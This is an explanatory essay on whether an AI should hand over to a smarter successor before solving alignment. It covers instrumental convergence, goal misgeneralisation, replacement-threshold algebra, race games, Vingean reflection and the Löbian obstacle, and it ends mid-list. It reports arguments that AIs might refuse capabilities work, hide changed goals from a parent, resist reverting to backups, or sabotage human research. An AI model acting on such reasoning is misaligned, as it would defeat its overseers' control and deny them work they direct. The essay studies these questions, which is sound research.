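# Whether an AI must solve the alignment problem before replacing itself with a smarter successor

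## The decision to hand over to a smarter successor

An AI that can design other AIs may one day be able to build one more capable than itself. The first AI, the parent, can then stay in place and keep pursuing its goals with the abilities it has, or hand over its work, resources and power to act to the more capable AI, the successor. The successor may be a separate system or a modified version of the parent. There are two views of what the parent must know before it hands over. On one view, it faces the same alignment problem that people face with AI, the problem of making a capable agent pursue the goals its makers intended. On the other, it need only establish, by testing and questioning the successor, that the successor is the better mind.

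Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, dates the idea of machines that build better machines to a 1959 paper by the statistician Irving John Good, who named it the "intelligence explosion" six years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that it would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He declined to guess what principles the designers of later machines would use.

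In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argued that a machine more intelligent than people can design a machine more intelligent than any that people can design. If people designed the first machine, it can therefore design one more intelligent than itself, and the same holds for each successor. This process continues only if each machine chooses to build its successor, and Chalmers thought a lack of motivation was the most likely obstacle. A machine might decline because its designers made it reluctant, or because it is intelligent enough to see that a successor would not be in its interests.

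Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that better reasoning makes an agent more likely to achieve its final goals (the things it pursues for their own sake), which favours a smarter successor. He also argues that an agent's present goals are more likely to be achieved if whatever acts for it later still has them, which counts against any successor that has lost them. The economist Joshua Gans, and later the legal scholar Peter Salib in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), argued that the risk of losing its goals could lead an AI to refuse to hand over at all. The handover may also be hard to reverse, since, as Salib notes, a successor with new goals would want to keep them and not revert to the original.

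Salib treats words like "want" and "decide" as shorthand that can be metaphorical throughout. The arguments assume only that an agent able to follow complex plans towards an objective will act as if it had wants and fears, whether or not it has an inner life.

### Three meanings of a good outcome

A handover can be good by one standard and bad by another. Chalmers separates agent-relative value, which is how good a future is for someone and for those they care about, from agent-neutral value, which is how good it is that such a future comes about at all. A handover involves at least two parties with a point of view, the parent AI and humanity, so "good" might mean good by the parent's goals, good for humanity, or good impartially. Chalmers says that replacing all humans with other systems would plausibly be bad for humans, but that there is a case that it would be good impartially if the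 value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity.

Suppose a parent AI's only final goal is to calculate decimals of pi, one of Bostrom's examples, and it succeeds completely in giving that goal to a far smarter successor. This is an excellent result by the parent's goals, because many more decimals will follow, but it is dangerous for humanity. Bostrom argues that an agent with this goal would in many situations have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to eliminate threats to itself, and people are made of resources and might be threats. From an impartial standpoint, the match between the two systems' goals adds no value. Any value in the resulting world would have to come from something else, perhaps from the successor's own existence, on the view that Chalmers describes.

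A successor perfectly aligned to a misaligned parent therefore produces an outcome that is good only by the parent's goals. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page published alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that an AI may well prefer to change itself, but not necessarily in the ways people would like. People sometimes grow kinder as they learn more, but a serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined may not.

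For this reason, we always need to say whom a successor is aligned to. A successor is aligned to the parent if the parent would endorse the pursuit of the successor's goals, and aligned to humanity if humanity would. Endorsement doesn't require identical goals, because an agent can have reasons to want a successor with different ones. Bostrom mentions, for example, an agent whose final goal is to become the kind of agent that is moved by compassion. If the parent is aligned to humanity, a successor aligned to the parent is probably good for people too. If the parent is not aligned to humanity, people may be better off if it fails to align its successor to itself, though a successor with goals that neither the parent nor humanity would endorse could be just as dangerous to them.

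### What it means to solve the alignment problem

The claim that a parent must "solve the alignment problem" before it hands over can be modest or enormous, depending on what counts as a solution. Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, offers a fairly modest definition, written for humans building superintelligent AI, by which he means AI vastly better than any human expert at almost every cognitive task. It has four parts:

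- Safety: humans avoid a "loss of control", in which AIs seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended, and end up as the dominant actors on the planet.
- Benefits: humans gain access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, whether or not they go on to use them.
- Creation: humans build superintelligent AI agents.
- Elicitation: humans become able to draw out those agents' main beneficial capabilities safely.

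In Carlsmith's terms, someone who never builds such agents has avoided the problem, and someone who builds them but can safely use them only for a few tasks, or only under heavy restriction, has handled it. A parent AI can also decline to build its successor, or build it and keep it isolated, working only on mathematics. It can do neither if it replaces itself with the successor.

Carlsmith sets aside five stricter standards. "Safety at all scales" would require being able to scale safely to the most powerful agents possible. "Fully competitive safety" would require doing that while keeping pace with the most reckless rival. "Permanent safety" would rule out loss of control forever, and "near-term safety" would do so for a few decades or so. "Complete alignment" would require AIs that fully share the values their makers would hold after ideal reflection. He thinks humans can get the main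 benefits without meeting any of these standards, and that safe superintelligent AIs would then be available to help with the harder ones. They could design the next generation of AI, or report that nobody can make it safe.

This leniency may not fully apply to a parent. Carlsmith traces the interest in complete alignment to the assumption that nobody can contain or correct a superintelligence once it exists, which he does not take for granted. He hopes that people will keep the ability to correct their AIs and shut them down. But a parent that has handed over its resources and stopped running can't correct its successor. Unless somebody else keeps that ability, the successor's goals have to be acceptable from the start and remain so.

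For a parent, solving the alignment problem means having a method that reliably gives a smarter agent the intended goals. A parent could get one acceptable successor without such a method. It might build twenty candidates by a process it barely understands, find one that shares its goals, and discard the rest. To do this, it would need a way to recognise the right candidate. If that successor later wanted a successor of its own, it would also lack a reliable method for making one.

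### Why intelligence and goals are separate matters

Three ideas explain why many researchers think the smartest candidate is not always the best one. If they are right, the best candidate may be hard to recognise.

The orthogonality thesis, in Bostrom's formulation, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is as useful for calculating pi as for philanthropy. Because the thesis is only about what is possible, an AI building a successor can't use it to work out how often a particular method would produce a particular goal.

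Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal, so that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's list includes preserving oneself, protecting one's goals, improving one's cognition and technology, and acquiring resources. Two successors with very different final goals may therefore behave alike for a long time.

Goal misgeneralisation is one way an AI can acquire the wrong goal during training. In Salib's short account, a subgoal that accompanied the intended goal becomes the AI's primary goal. For example, if the parent's approval always accompanied good work in training, the successor might learn to seek approval, and the difference would appear only when one occurred without the other.

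### The replacement threshold

A parent AI does not need to be certain that its successor shares its goals. How confident it needs to be depends on what it stands to gain and lose, and under some simplifying assumptions this can be calculated with simple algebra.

Let S be the value of staying, G the value of handing over to a successor that shares the parent's goals, and B the value of handing over to one with other goals, all on the scale of the parent's own goals. Let p be the probability that the successor shares those goals. Handing over then has an expected value of pG + (1 − p)B, and it beats staying when

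pG + (1 − p)B > S.

Subtracting B from both sides gives p(G − B) > S − B. As long as G is larger than B, dividing by G − B gives the replacement threshold, the probability above which the parent does better to hand over:

p* = (S − B)/(G − B).

Suppose S = 10 and G = 100. If a successor with other goals would leave the parent with nothing it values, then B = 0 and the threshold is 10/100, or 0.10. A parent that thinks its successor has a one-in-five chance of sharing its goals should then hand over. If a successor with other goals would actively harm what the parent values, so that B = −100, the threshold is 110/200, or 0.55, and the same parent should stay.

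The decision therefore depends heavily on how bad the bad case is, which depends on the parent's goals. For the pi-calculator, the worst outcome is that no more decimals are computed, so there is a limit to how low B can go. A parent that cares about preventing suffering has no such limit, because a successor might cause suffering on a large scale. Making the successor smarter does not by itself decide the question, because it may raise both the possible gain and the possible loss. With G = 1,000 and B still at 0, the threshold drops to 0.01. If B is −1,000 instead, the threshold is 0.505, and it approaches one half as equal and opposite stakes grow.

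The value of staying, S, includes the chance to hand over later with better evidence. If that chance raises S from 10 to 40, the threshold in the B = 0 case rises from 0.10 to 0.40. Bostrom observes that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need of intelligence of its own, so S is also higher for a parent that can safely consult a smarter system without handing over to it. A rival about to overtake the parent would lower S. The formula also allows for only two kinds of successor, but a real one might share most of the parent's goals and differ on a few. A fuller calculation would average over all those cases, though it would still need a probability for each.

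The formula takes p as an input, so it yields the same decision whether the parent's estimate of 0.9 is unfounded or based on good evidence. The parent therefore needs a justified probability, and the practical question is how to get one.

Bostrom gives three grounds for predicting what a superintelligent agent will be motivated to do. The first is that its designers could give it the goals they intended, which for a parent AI amounts to having solved the alignment problem. The second is inheritance from a template, as when an emulation of a human brain keeps that person's goals, though he warns that copying or enhancement could corrupt them. The third is instrumental convergence, which is of little use to the parent because it predicts much the same behaviour from successors with different final goals.

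A parent can also try to screen candidates. Suppose, with numbers made up for illustration, that only 5% of the successors a parent can build share its goals, and that it has a check which passes 90% of those and wrongly passes 1% of the others. Out of 10,000 candidates, 450 with shared goals would pass and so would 95 without, so a candidate that passes has about an 83% chance of sharing the parent's goals. That is above even the threshold of 0.55, although the parent has no general method. If the check wrongly passed half of the others, the chance would be under 9%.

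What matters, then, is whether the check responds to goals. There are four kinds of successor the parent might have in front of it:

| | Shares the parent's goals | Has other goals |
|---|---|---|
| Smarter than the parent | Worth G: the handover the parent wants | Worth B: a capable agent working for something else |
| Not smarter than the parent | Worth about S: little gained | Usually worth less than S: the parent's position goes to an agent with other goals |

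A test of intelligence alone can distinguish the top row from the bottom row, but not the cells within a row, and G and B are both in the top row. If smart successors pass the test equally often whatever their goals, a pass does not change the probability that a smart successor shares the parent's goals. The result would be evidence about the columns only if intelligence tends to bring good goals with it, which is disputed. Otherwise, if 5% of the smart candidates shared the parent's goals before the test, 5% of those that pass will share them too. The parent needs 10% even when the worst it can lose is everything it values.

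## The argument that the parent faces the same alignment problem

People's reasons for fearing a machine smarter than themselves seem to apply equally to an AI that builds one. If they do, a parent AI that understands the danger has a reason not to build its successor before solving the alignment problem.

### Gans's model

Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, made this argument for an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. In this standard example, a capable agent has the same reason as Bostrom's pi-calculator to take every resource it can reach. Gans (2018) reissued the paper through the US National Bureau of Economic Research, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2026.

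The model describes an economy based on power instead of trade, in which each agent can seize everything that weaker agents hold. People have power levels from 0 to 1. The AI starts at 0 and can spend resources to gain more power. Let f(s) be the resources held by people at power level s, and c(s) the resources the AI must spend to reach that level. When the AI's power rises slightly past s, it gains f(s) and spends c′(s), the extra resources needed for that step. If f(s) is greater than c′(s) at every level, the AI gains more than it spends at each step, so it continues until it is stronger than everyone and holds everything.

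Gans then makes two assumptions about how an AI gains power:

- An AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with narrower goals.
- Gaining power takes an AI that specialises in accumulating it.

To become stronger, the paperclip AI must therefore switch on another AI whose goal is power. That AI would use whatever it seized to gain more power. It would also be stronger than its maker, so it would seize its maker's resources too. The paperclip AI would end up with no paperclips, whereas it can make some if it leaves the power-seeking AI switched off, so it does. It would still build AIs to research better ways of making paperclips, since these have no power of their own and it can withhold resources from them. Gans concludes that under these assumptions the AIs would acquire resources only through voluntary trade, and people would be no worse off.

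In the replacement threshold, the model sets p, the probability that the successor shares the parent's goals, to zero. Handing over is then worth B, which is zero paperclips, so staying is better if it has any positive value. This makes the result easy to prove, but it means the model assumes that alignment fails instead of explaining why.

Gans considers two ways the paperclip AI might avoid the problem. First, it could give the power-seeking AI the goal of collecting resources and handing them over. Gans replies that such an AI could never be certain it had finished its job, so it would keep gathering power in case it needed more. Second, the paperclip AI could improve itself directly and keep its original goals. Gans says his paper cannot settle whether this is possible, but if it is, the AI would again seize everything.

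Salib calls Gans's assumptions contestable, though he lists them differently. He combines the two above into one and adds a second, that the AI cannot solve the alignment problem, which Gans defends in his replies to objections. Salib tries to reach a similar conclusion without relying on either assumption.

### Why copying the goal is not enough

An AI parent appears to have an advantage over human builders, whose goals are complicated, vague and partly hidden from them. An AI trained by machine learning has an objective function, the code that scores its behaviour during training, and could copy that code into its successor. Salib considers several ways of doing this, each tying the successor more closely to the parent.

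He begins with a parent that doesn't copy its goal at all. A paperclip AI builds a more powerful AI and tells it to collect steel, and the new AI starts to dismantle the hardware the parent runs on. Their goals are independent, meaning either can succeed without the other, so the two AIs compete for resources.

The parent could instead copy its objective function. But if the function gives the parent credit only for paperclips it makes itself, the copy will give the successor credit only for the successor's paperclips, and the parent will have built a stronger competitor. Salib expects goals to refer to their owner in this way by default, because a training process that rewarded an AI whenever anyone in the world made a paperclip would teach it very little. With goals like these, even an exact copy of the parent could be a rival.

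The parent could avoid this rivalry by having both AIs share a single objective function, with the same hardware and one stored score. It could also keep the function and retrain itself to become the successor. But Salib points out that the parent may not care about its objective function. Through goal misgeneralisation, it may have learned to value something that was only correlated with a high score in training.

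In his example, a parent trained to make paperclips was always rewarded for bending metal into the right shape, and came to value bending. It trains a successor on the same objective function. The successor discovers that casting paperclips is more efficient, earns large rewards for it, and comes to value casting. The successor is an improvement according to the objective function but a failure by the parent's own goals, since it will use up metal that the parent wanted to bend.

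Goal misgeneralisation can also make a plain copy of the function fail, even if the function gives credit for everybody's paperclips, because a successor trained on an exact copy can still learn a different goal. The parent would need to copy the goal it actually has, which is spread across billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To find it there, the parent would have to solve interpretability, the problem of understanding what goes on inside a trained model, which is also one of the main obstacles for human researchers.

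Researchers have observed goal misgeneralisation in simple systems. Salib cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an AI earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the AI was then tested with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

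Salib gives three reasons to expect the same of highly capable AIs. First, many possible goals correlate with the intended one in training, so an AI will probably earn its earliest rewards by pursuing one of those, and later training may build on it. Second, concrete goals are easier to plan around than abstract ones. For example, a person can decide what to do in the morning more easily by thinking about food than by thinking about how many distant descendants they will have. Third, an AI that aims directly at its objective function may tamper with the score, and developers will discard AIs they catch doing so.

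He concludes from this that aligning a successor is roughly as hard for an AI as for a human. The examples don't quite support that. They show that access to the objective function doesn't solve the problem, but not how often a successor would end up with goals that the parent rejects. The bending AI is also an extreme case, because it values only one thing and gets nothing from a successor that values another. A parent with many goals might endorse a successor that kept most of them. An AI parent may also have access to its own weights and training records, not just its objective function.

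### The order in which abilities arrive

A parent will refuse to build a successor on these grounds only if it recognises the danger. Salib therefore asks when an AI would acquire each of three abilities: to improve itself, to recognise the risk of doing so, and to align an improved AI to itself. An AI could acquire them in six possible orders. The table uses Salib's ratings of the danger to people.

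| Order of arrival | What the AI does | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement, risk, alignment | Improves itself for a while, then pauses until it has solved alignment | Moderate |
| Improvement, alignment, risk | Improves itself as far as it can without pausing | High |
| Risk, improvement, alignment | Waits until it can both improve itself and align the result | Low |
| Risk, alignment, improvement | Waits until it can both improve itself and align the result | Low |
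| Alignment, risk, improvement | Improves itself as far as it can once it is able to | High |
| Alignment, improvement, risk | Improves itself as far as it can once it is able to | High |

Salib thinks that the third row, in which an AI recognises the risk first and solves alignment last, is by far the most likely. He assumes that AIs improve fairly continuously on a scale of general ability, and so usually solve easier problems before harder ones. To recognise the risk, an AI needs to know only that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it needs that knowledge and enough skill in machine learning to go beyond the state of the art. Alignment is harder still, because an aligned AI is apparently a rare kind of capable AI. A search for one would probably turn up many ways to build a capable but misaligned AI first.

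The evidence available in 2024 fitted this order. Most people could follow the argument for AI risk, few could advance AI, and nobody had solved alignment. GPT-4, then a leading language model, could explain why a more capable AI might threaten a less capable one, but did not seem very good at machine learning research.

Salib also argues that the dangerous scenarios would be less alarming if they were likely. If AIs usually learned to align successors before they could build them, alignment would have to be easier than improving AI. People can already improve AI, so they would probably solve alignment soon. If AIs could align successors before they even understood the risk, alignment would have to happen without deliberate effort, which suggests that the orthogonality thesis is false. That would be good news for people only if AIs converged on values that people share, and Salib finds it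 hard to think of a mechanism that would make them converge on the values of whoever built them.

Recognising a risk does not always stop people from taking it. Many people who work on AI believe that it could be catastrophic and build it anyway. Salib attributes this partly to competition, which he thinks AIs could handle better than people do. An AI might also be excellent at improving models but have no goals to protect, and not consider what goals the improved models will have. Salib regards such systems as a serious danger, but he excludes them from his argument because, in his view, humans would be directing them, so they would not really be improving themselves.

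### The predicted plateau

If the third row is right, AIs should already understand why they shouldn't improve themselves by the time they are able to. Salib therefore predicted that progress would level off for a time once AIs matched an average person across cognitive tasks, "at least if the AIs have any say". That would give people a chance to solve alignment before the AIs did.

There was little sign of this in 2026. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, writes that leading AIs are now good enough at programming, mathematics and research to make the chain of successors Chalmers described, known as recursive self-improvement, plausible. Companies are starting to pursue it, and AI already speeds up some of the steps in creating the next model. As an informal test, Conitzer asked an AI to train the largest language model it could from scratch, and it did so after a single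 prompt. When he asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated many, apparently with some success.

This is only weak evidence against the prediction. The model the AI trained was far less capable than the AI and posed no threat to it. The AI was also carrying out a user's request, whereas the prediction is about AIs that act on their own goals and have some influence over what happens. Companies decide whether to build the next model, so progress can continue even if some AIs would prefer it to stop. In a more informative experiment, researchers would ask a capable AI to train its own replacement and vary whether the replacement would keep the AI's goals. If the AI understood the difference and worked equally hard in both cases, that would be evidence against the idea that it cares what its successor wants.

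An AI might also understand the risk and go ahead anyway. *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* suggests that an AI might care more about rapid progress than about its own survival, or might trust its successors to pursue its values. It argues that this trust would be misplaced, and that speeding up progress before anyone achieves robust alignment would be a mistake for any AI that does not value speed for its own sake.

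### Ways around the problem

One objection to the argument is that a parent already contains the goals it wants to pass on. Human builders have to put their values into a system that lacks them, while an AI might only have to leave its values unchanged as it improves everything else. But to do that reliably, it needs to know which parts of it encode its goals. If its goals are spread across its parameters, training meant to improve its mathematics could change them too. Starting from a system with the right goals may still make a good result more likely than starting from nothing, even if the parent has no method that guarantees one.

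When Salib posted a shorter version of his paper on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, a commenter proposed that an AI improve itself in small steps, keep backups, and restore one if its goals had shifted. Salib answered that the changed AI would not agree to go back to a backup, and that an AI could probably stop just before a shift only if it had solved interpretability.

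That is a good answer if the parent modifies the only running version of itself. It is less convincing if the parent stays in control and tests each change on an isolated copy, which it can delete even if the copy objects. Another commenter suggested using temporary copies to research alignment, deleting each one after a short time or a completed task, and allowing no copies of copies. The copies' goals would then have little time to drift. But before the parent hands over control to a modified copy, it still has to find out whether the copy's goals have changed, and the copy may have reason to hide a change.

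Some improvements may not affect the parent's goals. Commenters on the forum mentioned faster processors, more memory, better models of the world, and narrow AIs that serve as tools. One compared such improvements to adding a calculator or a search engine to a human brain, and thought the gains could make an AI clever enough to prove that deeper changes were safe. Salib agreed that some improvements are less risky. He suggested limiting the argument to improvements that could plausibly cause unplanned changes in an AI's goals, and expected the safer ones to bring smaller gains.

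It isn't always clear which improvements are safe. Bostrom argued that a human brain emulated at very high speed would behave quite differently from the original person, partly because the outside world would seem so slow. But if there are enough safe improvements, an AI could use them to improve well beyond human level and would have no reason to stop there. Salib's narrower argument would still apply to risky successors, but his prediction of a plateau would fail.

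A parent might also decide to gamble. Suppose its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and that it can make a million by itself, while a successor with the same goal could make a trillion. If a failed successor would make none, the replacement threshold is a million divided by a trillion, or one in a million. The parent should hand over if the chance of success is any higher than that, even if the successor will almost certainly fail. It also can't count on anyone else to build a good successor later, because nobody else values paperclips as much.

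This depends on the parent valuing the trillionth paperclip as much as the first. If it wants only a million and expects to make 900,000 by itself, the threshold is 0.9. So uncertainty about alignment doesn't stop every goal-directed parent, and it is least likely to deter those with unlimited goals and little to lose.

Lastly, careful AIs may not determine what happens. If 99 AIs out of 100 refuse to build a successor, the remaining one can still build it. AIs willing to do so may not be rare. Any AI with goals has a reason to care whether its successor pursues them, but an AI agent that carries out assigned tasks may have no goals beyond the task. Developers would also have an incentive to retrain an AI that refused to work on the next model, and over time this would favour AIs that don't refuse.

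Salib thinks that careful AIs could cooperate to prevent this, because there would be few of them at first, they might be able to show each other their code, and exact copies could predict each other's decisions. They might even sabotage human research to stop people from building something more capable. He acknowledges that showing code helps only if the other AI can understand it, which may again require interpretability. *Alignment Might Never Be Solved, By Humans or AI* argues that many of the obstacles to alignment are also obstacles to cooperation. The competition could continue indefinitely unless a single agent gains enough control to end it.

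### Rivals and the value of staying

Competition lowers S, the value of staying, and so lowers the replacement threshold. In the earlier example with G = 100 and B = 0, a rival that cuts S from 10 to 2 lowers the threshold from 10% to 2%. A parent with a 5% chance of success should stay if it has no such rival and hand over if it has one, even though it knows the same amount about alignment in both cases.

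The effect is much smaller if a bad successor would do serious harm. With B = −100, the same fall in S lowers the threshold only from 0.55 to 0.51. But if the rival's successor is likely to do nearly as much harm as the parent's own failure would, staying offers little protection. With S = −90 and B = −100, the threshold is 10/200, or 0.05.

S therefore depends on what the rival does, while the rival is making the same calculation about the parent. Conitzer analyses this kind of situation as a game with two players, each of which can start recursive self-improvement or not. His players are companies or countries, but they could equally be two parent AIs. Starting the process gives a player a benefit of 1 and does expected damage r to both players. If both start it, the damage may add up to 2r, or it may remain r because one process is enough to cause all of it. The payoffs to either player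 are:

| Who builds | Damage adds up | With r = 3/4 | Damage doesn't add up | With r = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 − 2r | −0.5 | 1 − r | −0.5 |
| Only this player | 1 − r | 0.25 | 1 − r | −0.5 |
| Only the other player | −r | −0.75 | −r | −1.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the damage adds up and r = 3/4, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma because each player does better by building whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither built. The same is true for any r between 1/2 and 1. A player that builds gets 1 − 2r instead of −r if the other builds, and 1 − r instead of 0 if the other waits, so building is better whenever r is below 1. Both players would prefer that neither built whenever 1 − 2r is below 0, which means r is above 1/2. If r is below 1/2, both players gain from building. If r is above 1, building hurts the builder more than it helps, so neither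 player has a reason to build.

When the damage isn't cumulative, the game is never a Prisoner's Dilemma. If r is below 1, both players gain from building. If r is above 1, each should wait if the other waits and build if the other builds. This second case is a Stag Hunt, and Salib suspected in a footnote that AI development might be one. Conitzer compares it to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived there alone, but if one neighbour will light them anyway, the other may as well enjoy some. He thinks they could end up in this position through habit, if they had always lit small candles safely and now had only large ones.

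Conitzer expects the truth to lie between these two versions. Suppose the second process adds a fraction k of the first one's damage. The game is then a Prisoner's Dilemma when r is between 1/(1 + k) and 1, and a Stag Hunt when r is between 1 and 1/k. With k = 0.5, these ranges are 0.67 to 1 and 1 to 2. So the more the two processes share the same risk, the less the game resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma and the more its outcome depends on what each player expects the other to do.

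In the Stag Hunt with no added damage, a player that builds gets 1 − r whatever the other does. If it thinks the other will build with probability q, waiting is worth −rq on average, so waiting is better when q is below 1 − 1/r. A parent should therefore wait if it thinks the chance that its rival will build is less than one in three when r = 3/2, or less than two in three when r = 3. Greater danger makes restraint easier to sustain, provided both players recognise the danger.

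The parents may not agree on how large r is. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which people should start recursive self-improvement. The suggestions ranged from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to gaining a deep understanding of alignment. He thinks they varied so much because some participants imagined the result as a more powerful version of current AI, while others imagined an AI whose actions people could not understand at all. Two parents that disagreed this widely could see themselves as playing different games, and one might see a reason to wait where the other saw a reason to build.

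The difficulty of alignment therefore gives a goal-directed parent a reason for caution, but it doesn't make replacement impossible or even irrational. If the potential gain is enormous or a rival is dangerous, the parent may do better to hand over even to a successor that is unlikely to share its goals, though it needs better evidence about the successor when it has more to lose.

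## Approving a successor by proof

The most reliable evidence a parent could have is a mathematical proof that handing over will serve its goals. A strategic successor, one with different goals, can fake good behaviour while the parent is judging it, but it can't produce a valid proof of a false statement as long as the axioms are true. The parent could check each step itself, so it would not matter who wrote the proof. However, it is hard to prove anything useful about an agent smarter than oneself, and more computing power would not remove the part of the difficulty that comes from logic.

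### Judging a design without knowing the moves

An AI can't approve a smarter successor by working out everything it will do and checking that each action is good. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, explains why, using the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. The principle, named after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, is that a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one in any domain too complicated for perfect play. It doesn't apply to noughts and crosses, which is simple enough to play perfectly.

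The stronger people think a chess program is, the more confident they can be that it will win, and the less confident they can be about its next move. Arbital calls this Vingean uncertainty. But predicting a win depends on knowing that the program is trying to win. If it were trying to lose, its skill would make a loss more likely. A parent AI that knows only that its successor is very capable can therefore predict that the successor will get what it wants, but not what the world will then be like.

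A commenter on the Arbital page objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves by doing all its computations by hand. This is true with enough time, and a parent that has its successor's code could also simulate the successor. But if the parent could do this as fast as the successor runs, it would already be as capable, because it could take whatever actions the simulation produced. A slower simulation may let the parent check only a few of the millions of decisions the successor will make after the handover.

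The parent therefore has to judge the successor by its design. Arbital uses the term *Vingean reflection* for reasoning about an agent whose exact future actions one cannot predict. Deep Blue's programmers, for example, didn't know what moves it would make against Kasparov, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations of the game, which gave them good reason to believe that it was trying to win and reasoning effectively. In a proof, the parent can mention the successor's actions only in general statements, such as "every action the successor takes will have passed a certain check".

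*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) lists Vingean reflection among the open problems of "robust delegation", in which an agent builds a more intelligent successor to help with its goals. The first agent has all the power in the sense that it decides what to build, but the successor has it in the sense that it is far more intelligent.

### The Gödel machine

In a 2007 chapter, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. The machine searches for proofs while it works on its tasks. It starts from axioms that describe its hardware, its current program, its environment and the utility it should maximise. It switches to a new program when it proves the "target theorem" that switching now would yield more expected utility than keeping the current one.

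The present program will keep searching if it stays in charge, so the proof must also show that replacing it now is better than waiting. In terms of the replacement threshold, the machine must prove that pG + (1 − p)B is greater than S, where S includes the value of waiting. The theorem is about an expected value, so the machine does not have to prove that the new program will certainly do well. But it must derive that expected value, including the probability p that the successor shares its goals, from its axioms.

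Approving a successor by proof is rarely practical. Suppose a chess program could adopt a rule of thumb that saves time in most positions but misses the best move in a few. Whether the rule helps depends on which positions come up, which the rules of chess don't determine. A programmer would test it in a thousand games. A Gödel machine could use the results only if its axioms specified how to turn them into probabilities. Proofs about complicated programs can also be extremely long. Even a valid proof can lead to a bad rewrite if the axioms describe the hardware or the environment incorrectly. The later Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes instead of requiring proof.

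### The Löbian obstacle

Even a parent AI with perfect axioms and unlimited time would have trouble approving a successor like itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in a 2013 draft on "tiling agents", which approve successors similar to themselves, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

Let T be the parent's theory, meaning its axioms and rules of inference, and assume that T is consistent and includes ordinary arithmetic. T proves a statement if the statement follows from the axioms by the rules. Suppose the parent takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe, where "safe" stands for whatever standard the parent applies. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule but is better at finding proofs. Handing over is itself an action, so the parent first needs a proof that handing over is safe. The obvious argument has three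 steps:

1. The successor takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe. The parent can establish this by reading the successor's code.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, the action is safe.
3. Therefore, everything the successor does is safe.

The parent needs step 2 because it doesn't know in advance which actions the successor will take, so it can't check the successor's proofs one at a time. It needs the general claim that, for every statement φ of the relevant kind, if T proves φ, then φ is true. Logicians write this as □φ → φ, where □φ means "T proves φ", and call the full set of such claims the soundness schema of T. In *The Loebian Obstacle and Why You Should Care*, which condenses Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's argument, the parent gets stuck here because no formal system of this kind can prove its own soundness schema.

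The reason is Löb's theorem: if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent theory containing arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and let T+ be T with the added axiom that φ is false. T+ also proves □φ → φ, so it proves that T does not prove φ. But T proves φ exactly when assuming that φ is false leads to a contradiction, that is, when T+ is inconsistent. T+ therefore proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, T+ must be inconsistent, so T proves φ.

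If T proved □φ → φ for every φ, then by Löb's theorem it would prove every φ, including 0 = 1. Limiting the claim to statements about safety doesn't help. If T proved, for every action, that the action is safe whenever T proves it safe, then T would prove every action safe, and the parent could approve a catastrophic one.

The parent can act on T's proofs without proving that T is reliable. The obstacle arises when it has to prove something about another agent that relies on T. The parent's designers could add an exception to its rule, allowing it to hand over without a safety proof to any successor with the same rule and exception. The parent would then be acting on its designers' confidence in T instead of on a proof, and no successor could adopt a better theory.

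Löb's theorem can also distort the comparison between handing over and staying. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and searches for proofs about what it would get. It takes the $5 if it can prove the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing", and otherwise takes the $10. If a proof exists, the agent will find it and take the $5, which makes the statement true. The first half is true because the agent does get $5, and the second half is true because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The agent can prove all of this, so it can prove that the statement is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem the statement is therefore provable, and the agent takes the $5. In the same way, a parent could turn down an excellent successor because it had proved that the successor would be worthless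 if it handed over.

### Weaker theories and fallback plans

The simplest solution is to give the successor a weaker theory, because T may be able to prove a weaker theory sound even though it can't prove its own soundness. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, and let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁. A parent that uses T₂ can approve a successor that uses T₁, and that successor can approve one that uses T₀. The series ends there, after two handovers. Starting with T₁₀₀ allows a hundred handovers, but each successor can prove less than the one before, even if it is faster and better at finding proofs.

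Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, adapts a proof by Benja Fallenstein and himself that sets out exactly what a parent would have to know. His parent has two parts. A suggester looks for an action together with a proof that the action does at least as well as a fallback plan, and a verifier carries out the action only if the proof is valid. If the suggester finds nothing, the parent follows its fallback plan. To approve a successor, the parent must prove four things in its own theory T:

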